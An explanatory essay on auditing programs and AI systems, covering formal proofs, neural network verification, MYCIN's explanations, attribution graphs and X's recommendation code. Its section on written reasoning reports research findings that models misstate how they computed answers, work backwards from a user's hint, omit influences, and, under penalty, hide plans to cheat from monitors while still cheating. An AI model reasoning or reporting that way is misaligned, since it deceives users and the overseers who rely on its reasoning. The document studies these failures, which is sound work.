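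It is easier to say whether a store of facts has beliefs than whether a neural network does, because the store holds whatever someone has entered or the rules derive. Even so, after the edit the program lists the ministry's location as Berlin but still sends its parcels to Bonn, so where it "believes" the ministry to be depends on which function the auditor checks.

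## Checking a stated property

After an edit or an update, an auditor can collect only as many answers from a system as time allows. But many claims cover every answer the system could give, such as the claim that a lender never approves someone who recently defaulted. Auditors check such claims in three ways.

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs, so it can refute such a claim but can seldom establish it. Static analysis examines a program's text without running it, usually to find one kind of error, such as division by zero. To stay fast, an analysis may consider more behaviour than the program can produce, which leads to false alarms, or it may skip some cases and miss errors. Verification proves the claim for the whole range of inputs. It overlaps with static analysis, since an analysis that skips nothing and finds no possible division by zero has proved there is none.

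### What should happen when income rises

An auditor might check that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. As a specification, this means that for every repayment r, both values of d, and every pair of incomes i and i′ with i′ at least as large as i, if the system approves (i, r, d), it must also approve (i′, r, d).

The proof for the lender's code takes a few lines. Suppose the code approves (i, r, d). Then R1 did not refuse it, so r ≤ 0.4i, and R2 did not refuse it, so d = 0. Because i′ ≥ i, we have r ≤ 0.4i ≤ 0.4i′, so R1 doesn't refuse (i′, r, d) either. R2 doesn't depend on income, so the code approves (i′, r, d).

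This argument relies on 0.4 being positive. If the program reads the limit from a settings file, the property holds only when the limit in that file isn't negative, and a verification tool will not complete the proof until the auditor adds this condition. A negative limit is an unlikely mistake, but attempting the proof shows the auditor that the property depends on a file outside the program.

In the lender's small network, the unit ReLU(i − 9) switches on only above an income of 9, so the auditor can split the problem into two cases:

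- Up to 9, each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.4 to the score. More income can only help, and the property holds.
- Above 9, each extra 1,000 changes the score by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. More income hurts.

The second case contains a counterexample. The network refuses the earlier applicant, who has an income of 11, a repayment of 3.5 and no default, but would approve the same applicant with an income of 9, where the score is 0.1. The auditor now has a proof for one range of incomes and a failure in the other, which is as good an answer as the auditor could get from the code.

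### What Rice's theorem rules out

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a stated property, if the property concerns what the program computes rather than how its text looks. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation for every such property that at least one program has and at least one lacks.

No tool can always determine whether a program approves at least one applicant. Suppose one could. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then applies the lender's rules, which approve some applicants. The new program would approve somebody if Q eventually stops and nobody if Q runs forever, so the tool could be used to determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

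The theorem rules out only a method that gives a correct answer for every program. People can still prove properties of particular programs, as with the lender's rules. They can also restrict the language. If programs may only compare numbers and multiply them by constants, with no loops, a tool can check every case and will always finish. An analysis that is allowed to answer "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and the programmer can rewrite the parts it can't resolve.

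So Rice's theorem doesn't explain why so little software comes with a proof. Cost explains it much better.

### What full proofs have cost

The best-known full proof covers seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. *SafeJIT* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and the rest into frameworks and tools.

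The proof uses refinement. The researchers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed design. They then proved that the C code can do only what the design allows, and that the design can do only what the specification allows. For some processors, automatic tools extend the proof to the machine code, so an auditor does not have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the kernel prevents one program from changing another's data without permission.

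These proofs rest on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, including that the hardware works, that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 project reports that it has found no functional defects in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers reported these results themselves, but the comparison is still fairly good because the project and its standards are roughly the same for all the code, and only the proof coverage differs.

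Changes also take a lot of work to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that one new feature of seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. It also cites a study of large verification projects in which proof length grew with the square of statement length. If that pattern holds, doubling the length of a specification would quadruple the length of its proof.

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which might translate a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof and program in the language Rocq.

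Yang, Chen and colleagues, who had no part in that proof, tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and looked for results that disagreed. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. This included CompCert at first, but its errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. About six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011.

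The same pattern appeared recently in a program written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. The fault was in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof relied on that software being correct. An auditor who receives a proof should therefore focus testing on its assumptions.

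### Proofs written by AI

Language models have begun to change how much work these proofs take. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model with 7 billion weights to prove theorems from the seL4 project. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems, whereas the best earlier attempt had averaged 27.06% on a selection of 340. The model had been trained on other proofs from the same project, and people had already stated and proved every theorem. Verifying a new kernel is much harder, because somebody has to work out which theorems to prove.

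In two more recent projects, AI agents wrote the proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof for xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching, and *SafeJIT* reports one for an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run.

| System | Who wrote the proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | About 3 person-years |
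| seL4 | People | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 | AI agents under human direction | 102 calendar days |
| SafeJIT | AI agents | 29 calendar days |

The rows are not directly comparable because a calendar day can include many agents working at once, the systems differ, and the seL4 team had to build tools that were available to later projects. The xv6 project also needed a lot of supervision: its developers sent 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day, and the longer ones settled design questions. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, using subscriptions that cost less than $3,000 in total, plus rented computers. Even allowing generously for all this, the cost has clearly fallen a long way.

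An auditor can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. *SafeJIT* says the agent "cannot talk its way past the kernel", meaning the small core of the checker. The auditor does have to look for commands such as Isabelle's "sorry", which lets people leave a step unproved for later. Zhang and colleagues counted any proof with such a command as a failure, and an auditor should too.

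Proving that code has a stated property can still take a lot of time. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) had a coding agent build parts of a compiler in two ways. In one, the agent proved that each part would always work correctly. In the other, the compiler produces evidence each time it runs, and a checker confirms that this particular translation is right. The full proofs took significantly more development time and needed repair when the code later changed. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs so slow to check that the agents could not work by rechecking a whole file after each edit, even on a machine with 128 processor cores.

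When proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty also shifts to the specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a large collection of security software with machine-checked proofs, and some defects still got through. One was an ordering error in deriving a cryptographic key. The code satisfied the specification given to the prover but not the published standard, which existed only in prose. Published test cases, trials with other software and human review caught the defects that the proofs had missed.

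Agents can also write the specifications. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases, with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. An auditor can use the bug reports immediately but needs to read the theorems before relying on them, because a true theorem may have little to do with what the auditor wanted to know.

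### Bounding the outputs of a network

Networks have an advantage over code here. A plain feedforward network has no loops, so it always finishes, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. If its units are ReLUs, each one is either on or off, and once the auditor fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula. Because there are finitely many combinations of states, a tool could in principle check them all and settle any specification made up of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

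The trouble is the number of combinations, which can double with every unit. Tools avoid most of them by bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the lender's network approves everyone who has no default, an income between 8 and 11, and a repayment of at most 3. The tool bounds each term of the score:

- 0.4·ReLU(i) is at least 3.2.
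- ReLU(r) is at most 3.
- 0.5·ReLU(i − 9) is at most 1.

The score is therefore at least 3.2 − 3 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is below 0, so the tool can't yet determine whether the property holds. The bound is also too low, because it combines the lowest income in the first term with the highest in the third, and no applicant can have both incomes at once.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem where the bound is too loose. For incomes from 8 to 9, the third term is zero, and the score is at least 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. For incomes from 9 to 11, the score is 4.5 − 0.1i − r, which is at least 4.5 − 1.1 − 3 = 0.4. Both bounds are positive, so the network approves everyone in the range. If a branch remains undecided, the tool splits it again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

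Better bounds reduce the need to split. A tool can keep each unit between two straight lines instead of between a lowest and a highest value. For incomes from 8 to 11, ReLU(i − 9) is never above the line ⅔(i − 8). If the tool substitutes this line for the unit, it finds that the score is at least 0.2 and doesn't need to split.

### From aircraft to photographs

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers trained 45 small networks for it, each with 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check, along with Reluplex, a tool for checking them. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took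 seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

Researchers now measure progress in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools, the best of which again combined bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each combination. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

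The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each of its 18 specifications requires that the classification of one photograph stay the same under small changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18. But each proof covers only small changes to one photograph and gives no guarantee for other photographs.

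For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the limits are much tighter. The two vision transformers in the competition had between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 20,000 times as many. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications for the two vision transformers. Chatbots are harder still to check because they run the network once for every token and feed each result back in. A fixed maximum length makes the number of possible conversations finite, but this doesn't help in practice.

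Other specifications in the competition require that a controller keeps an aircraft stable, that small changes don't fool a malware detector, or that an estimate rises when an input rises. The property about income is of the last kind. It compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's new file format can express but the old one could not. Four tools found a counterexample to every specification in a new set of 50 named for monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks. The organisers had not yet published a description of the set, so it is hard to judge how much the failures matter.

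Training a network to be verifiable by tools reduces its accuracy. One classifier in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value of small photographs. It classified only 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, and tools could certify that its answer stayed correct under all such changes for 35% of photographs. Even with networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN exceeded the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 specifications.

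### Can others check the verdict?

Anyone can check a counterexample from a network verifier by running the network on it, but a verdict that the property holds is harder to check. The seL4 proof is a file that an independent checker can go through step by step, whereas most network verifiers only report "holds", so the auditor has to trust a large and complicated program. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, though most of the failures came from a formatting bug in a single tool. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce checkable proofs.

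On the vision transformer test, for example, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 specifications hold, 77 more than the overall winner could prove. Nobody has refuted any of these verdicts, but the test's builders had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a false "holds" would probably have gone unnoticed. On other tests, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect. An auditor can't tell from the score whether ACT is much better at transformers or is making mistakes.

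Rounding creates another gap. Many tools analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round, so a network might in practice refuse an applicant whose exact score is slightly above zero. This resembles the gap between a program's source and its machine code, and auditors need to treat both as assumptions to state and test.

### Searching with gradients

An auditor with the weights can also search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing. The gradient of a network's output tells how much the output would change with a small change in each input, and the auditor can calculate it for all inputs at once in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. Take an applicant with an income of 10, a repayment of 3.4 and no default. The lender's network gives a score of 0.1 and approves. The gradient for income is −0.1, so the search raises the income, and just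 above 11 it reaches a refusal. The lender's code offers no such hint, because its answer stays at "approve" until it jumps to "refuse". (An auditor of the code can read the condition in R1 and solve it, which is better still, as long as the conditions are simple enough.)

In the competition, one test contained 1,080 specifications for small networks that classify sentences. A deliberately simple tool that follows gradients found counterexamples to 662 of them, as many as any other tool. A tool that used only inputs and outputs found them for 203. The two tools differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that gradients help a great deal.

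A failed search still doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Another test, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from this kind of search. The simple tool found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Every method so far needs a specification, but a system can meet its specification and still work badly. A lending program that refuses everyone satisfies the property about income, and so does the faulty version of the lender's program that reads yearly income instead of monthly.

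The sentence classifiers illustrate a deeper problem. The test was motivated partly by European legislation requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and one of the two classifiers is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. To get something a tool could check, the test's designers took a question, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those lists and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere inside it. The tools proved this for 418 of the test's 1,080 boxes, some of which are for medical questions.

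A proof for one of these boxes is exact, but it covers lists of numbers, some of which may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample among those may be harmless. A new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The classifier also only recognises the question, so the proof doesn't show whether the chatbot then answers honestly.

To check the claim that a system does not deceive its users, an auditor would need a specification of deception. Deceiving someone means, roughly, leading them to believe something you take to be false. The specification would therefore have to define, in terms of the system's inputs, outputs and internal state, what a user will believe after reading a reply and what the system takes to be true. Nobody knows how to define either in general. A simpler rule, that the system must never output a false sentence, would ban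 fiction and still permit true sentences that mislead.

Symbolic code does not remove this problem. Suppose an applicant has defaulted recently and also asks for too large a repayment, so that R1 and R2 both refuse the application. The lender's program sends a letter explaining that the repayment is more than 40% of income. The explanation is true, but the applicant will reasonably conclude that a smaller loan would be approved, when the recent default would still rule it out. Once the auditor has thought of this case, they can write a specification that the letter must name every rule that refuses the application, and prove that the code meets it. The proof would rule out only this way of misleading an applicant, and the auditor would still have to think of the others.

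## Tracing one decision

To check whether a refusal letter gives the real reason, an auditor needs a trace, a record of the steps that one application went through. People call a trace an "explanation", but they also use that word for justifications and counterfactuals. A justification gives reasons for thinking a rule is right, such as figures on which borrowers fell behind. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output.

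Even in a tiny program, the trace of a decision may not show what would have changed it. Suppose an applicant has an income of 8, a repayment of 3.5 and a recent default. If the program stops at the first rule that refuses, the trace ends at R1, because 3.5 is more than 40% of 8. A letter based on that trace would correctly give the repayment as the reason for refusal. But a repayment of 3.0 would not have helped, since R2 would then have refused the applicant. Neither the trace nor the counterfactual shows whether 40% is a sensible limit.

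For the applicant with an income of 11, a repayment of 3.5 and no default, the code's trace is a list of rules. Neither R1 nor R2 leads to a refusal, so the application is approved under R3. The network's trace is the sum 4.4 − 3.5 − 1.0 = −0.1, which means a refusal. The last term comes from the unit that switches on above an income of 9.

Both traces are exact. In the network's trace, the fault is in the smallest of the three contributions, so an auditor who read only the largest ones would miss it. Changing the income from 11 to 10 makes the fault obvious, because the score would then be 0 and the network would approve.

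An auditor with the weights can make the same kind of record for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 3.5 trillion. Reading them at one per second would take more than 100,000 years. An ordinary program can also execute billions of instructions in a few seconds, but its programmers divided the work into functions. An auditor can treat the call to "defaulted" as one step, check its input and output, and open it up only if the result looks wrong. A network's units have no names, and each can serve many concepts at once, so although the record is exact, almost no line of it means anything to a reader, and an auditor has no obvious way to condense it.

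### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, could explain its own runs. It worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules for inferring the organism's identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which it resolved by applying more rules or asking the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN stored each consultation as a history tree. The tree recorded every goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and, if a rule failed, which condition it failed on.

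In one example, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program moves one step up the tree and prints Rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up to Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

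The HOW command goes down the tree instead. When asked how it established the point about oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

The record of failures lets MYCIN explain things it did not do. In another consultation, a doctor asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be taking steroids. The program replies that Rule 543 could have used this information, but its data already showed that the patient had not received any.

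MYCIN produced these explanations by printing the rules it had run, using a fixed English template for each of the 60 basic elements a rule could contain. As long as the templates were right, an explanation couldn't describe a rule that had played no part in the decision.

### What the rules left out

Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that the explanations taught them surprisingly little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives this example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN contained neither fact, because it could choose drugs correctly without them.

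An auditor who traces a decision to withhold tetracycline from a six-year-old will find this rule but not the reason for it. If the infection threatened the child's life and no other drug would work, a doctor who knew that the rule was meant to prevent stained teeth might well accept them. Someone who had only the rule couldn't tell whether an exception was reasonable. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that the rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside also omits its rationale, since it doesn't mention that the two drugs reinforce each other.

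Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively, so the experts had not necessarily withheld anything. In the 1970s he thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he described it more cautiously as a rationale written after the fact, which helps people understand why somebody wrote the rule and improve it later but doesn't prove the rule correct. An auditor who receives a justification therefore needs to check it as well as the rule.

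The rules also contained a strategy that nobody had written down. One rule begins "If age is greater than 17 and the patient is an alcoholic". The age condition, though it looks medical, is there to stop the program from asking about a small child's drinking. Swapping the two conditions would leave the logic unchanged but make the program ask that question. Similarly, Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacteria, so MYCIN determines whether the patient has meningitis before it considers what kind. A doctor chose that order, but the program had no record of why.

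The order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a goal was accidental, because it followed the rule numbers, and these reflected when each rule was entered. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. The order of conditions within a rule was deliberate, but the two kinds of order look the same in a trace. An auditor can therefore establish what the program did first, but has to ask its authors whether they intended that order.

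### Running the decision again

MYCIN built its history tree while the doctor was still using the program. An auditor usually arrives after the decision, so the audit depends on what the developer logged. For the lender, a sufficient log would contain the application, the credit record as it stood at the time, the date (which R2 depends on), the settings and the exact version of the program.

With such a log, an auditor can run the decision again to check the log. If the outcome differs, something in the log is wrong or missing. If it matches, the auditor can record steps that the original run didn't log, or change one input to test a counterfactual. A single match is weak evidence that the auditor has the right program, since many programs would approve the same applicant. A few thousand matches, including applicants close to the limits, are much stronger evidence.

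A network can give different outputs for the same input even when the developer turns off random sampling. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, and a tiny difference is occasionally enough to change a token and everything after it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab describe sending one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and getting 80 different replies. When they fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Developers can therefore make a network's decisions repeatable if they accept the slowdown, but the auditor still has to find something readable in the run.

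### Attribution graphs

The most developed attempt to do this for language models comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph, a map of the steps from one prompt to one output token:

1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. It has up to 30 million features, of which only a small number are active at any token. Training rewards it for matching the output of the original blocks and penalises it for using many features at once.
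2. They run the original model on the prompt to be traced. They save its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and treat them as fixed.
3. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add an error term equal to the difference. On this one prompt, the corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
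4. They calculate the links. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. Each contribution is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the link.
5. They prune the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
6. They read texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
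7. They strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The sums in step 4 are of the same kind as the lender's 4.4 − 3.5 − 1.0, except for the error terms. Suppose a feature for Texas has an input of 2.0, made up of 1.2 from features for Dallas, 0.3 from the word "state" and 0.5 from error terms. The sum is exact, but a quarter of it has no explanation. Without the error terms and the fixed attention, the replacement is a rough copy. The largest one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.)

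*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

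Another of their cases closely resembles MYCIN's WHY. They described a pregnant woman with pain under the ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph passes through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition not named in the prompt. When they suppressed those features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which would fit the gallbladder disorders it had also represented.

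When a different patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model asked about chest pain. That question helps distinguish two possible heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that this share is hard to measure precisely. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. The graphs also take time and skill to read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

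The method sometimes fails to explain an answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, the answer came largely from a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

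They also tried a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The replacement copies the model worst on text unlike its training text, which is a problem for auditors because they will often want to trace strange inputs.

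By default, the graphs show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on in conversations, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, an auditor needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph leaves them out. To find a missing feature among tens of millions, researchers need to suspect it already or compare the prompt with a similar one. MYCIN's history tree, by contrast, has an entry for every rule that failed.

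Most of the work since then has focused on attention. Anthropic's researchers have published a way to break it down into interactions between features. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built replacement models that cover attention as well as the feed-forward blocks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights. This work addresses the kind of failure in the multiple-choice example, though on a model far smaller than the leading ones. The figure of a quarter describes the tools of early 2025 and is not necessarily a permanent limit.

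### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is far easier to read than an attribution graph, but an auditor can't rely on it as a trace of the decision. It is part of the model's output, and the computation that produced the answer may have been different from the reasoning it describes.

Lindsey and colleagues found that, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In their view, the model learned to describe arithmetic from text written by people, but training gave it a different way of doing it.

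In a more troubling case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. When the problem needed only the square root of 64, the written steps matched the computation, and a wrong hint didn't change the final answer.

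In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned this. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

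The test measures whether a model mentions one particular influence, a hint, which it can follow without any written work. The result therefore doesn't show that written reasoning is false three quarters of the time. When a problem is too long for a model to solve in its internal activity alone, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the computation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this kind of reasoning is much harder to disguise from someone monitoring it. An auditor can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

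Even then, the auditor is relying on a habit that training can change. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it for writing about plans to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions but still cheated often. So even if one model's written reasoning tests well, the next model's may still be unreliable.

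### X's published recommendation code

Many products combine code with a trained model, so the trace of one decision passes through both. Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. A neural network estimated how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula then multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results. The published multipliers included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.

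Suppose the network gave a post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. Counting only these three, the score would be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 − 0.001 × 369 = 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.369 = −0.049.

An auditor could see from this that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report outweighed everything else. With a chance of one in ten thousand, the score would have been about 0.28. But the company withheld the network's weights, so nobody outside the company could find out why the network had estimated one in a thousand rather than one in ten thousand.

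The 2023 code also contained labels for posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and for posts by Democrats and Republicans. The company's engineers soon removed these labels and said they had used them only for statistics. An auditor can check that claim in the code by slicing forwards from the labels to see whether they reach the ranking, although the answer covers only the code that the company published.

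In January 2026, X published the code of a new system. Musk had promised to release all the code that determines which posts and advertisements users see, and to update it every four weeks with notes on the changes, PPC Land reported. A transformer adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model now does the ranking, and X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules of thumb. An auditor has less to read because much of what programmers used to write down is now in the weights.

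In the documentation released with the ranking model in January, X (2026) describes the model as "JAX example code" (JAX is a programming library), not as the exact program behind the feed. On 15 May, X added a pipeline that people can run from start to finish and new components for understanding content, handling advertisements and finding candidate posts.

An auditor can learn from this code where posts come from, partly accounts the user follows and partly a wider search, and how the system processes them before and after ranking. To trace why one post appeared above another, the auditor would also need the weights in use that day, the user's history and the list of candidate posts. With different weights, the auditor could trace a ranking exactly, but it would not be the ranking the user saw.

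An auditor can establish some facts about the model from the code, without the weights, provided that X runs the code it has published. For example, the ranking model's attention mask keeps information from passing between candidate posts, so a post's predicted engagement doesn't depend on which other candidates the model scores alongside it.

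## When there is too much to read

Somebody had to find and read the right passage in a large body of code to learn that X's ranking model scores each post separately. People can read any line of a program, but they may not read every line, or read every line correctly, and this becomes less likely as the program grows. Suppose an auditor misreads one line in 10,000. The chance of reading 10,000 lines without a mistake is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For 100,000 lines, it is about 1 in 22,000. The Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines.

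An auditor with a precise question can skip most of the code, since a slice on the lending decision leaves out everything that can't affect it. Security faults are harder to isolate this way because, in a language such as C, a mistake in the code that opens an applicant's uploaded payslip might let an attacker overwrite data elsewhere in memory, including the decision.

### What human reviewers find

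In an experiment published in 2013, security researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain such results. In PortSwigger's *The road to DevSecOps isn’t always the smoothest*, Alberto Bacchelli of the University of Zurich says that developers often miss vulnerabilities they might have known how to detect. A later online experiment tested whether 146 participants, mostly software developers, would notice a common mistake, a program's failure to check the data it receives. They found it much more easily when the code suggested a familiar kind of attack. Prompting them to look for the mistake also helped, but many still missed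 it when they couldn't see such an attack. So an auditor probably has a better chance of finding a flaw by asking whether anything besides the credit record can trigger R2 than by asking whether the code looks all right.

Review catches some faults. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, including common types that reviewers can discover. It is much harder to establish how many reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in real software. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) write in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* that research on review often concentrates on known vulnerabilities and neglects the coding weaknesses that can lead to them.

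### A fault that lasted 27 years

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have searched their own code for security faults since the 1990s. Anthropic says it has a reputation as one of the most security-hardened operating systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD. An outsider could have used the fault to crash a machine over a network, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

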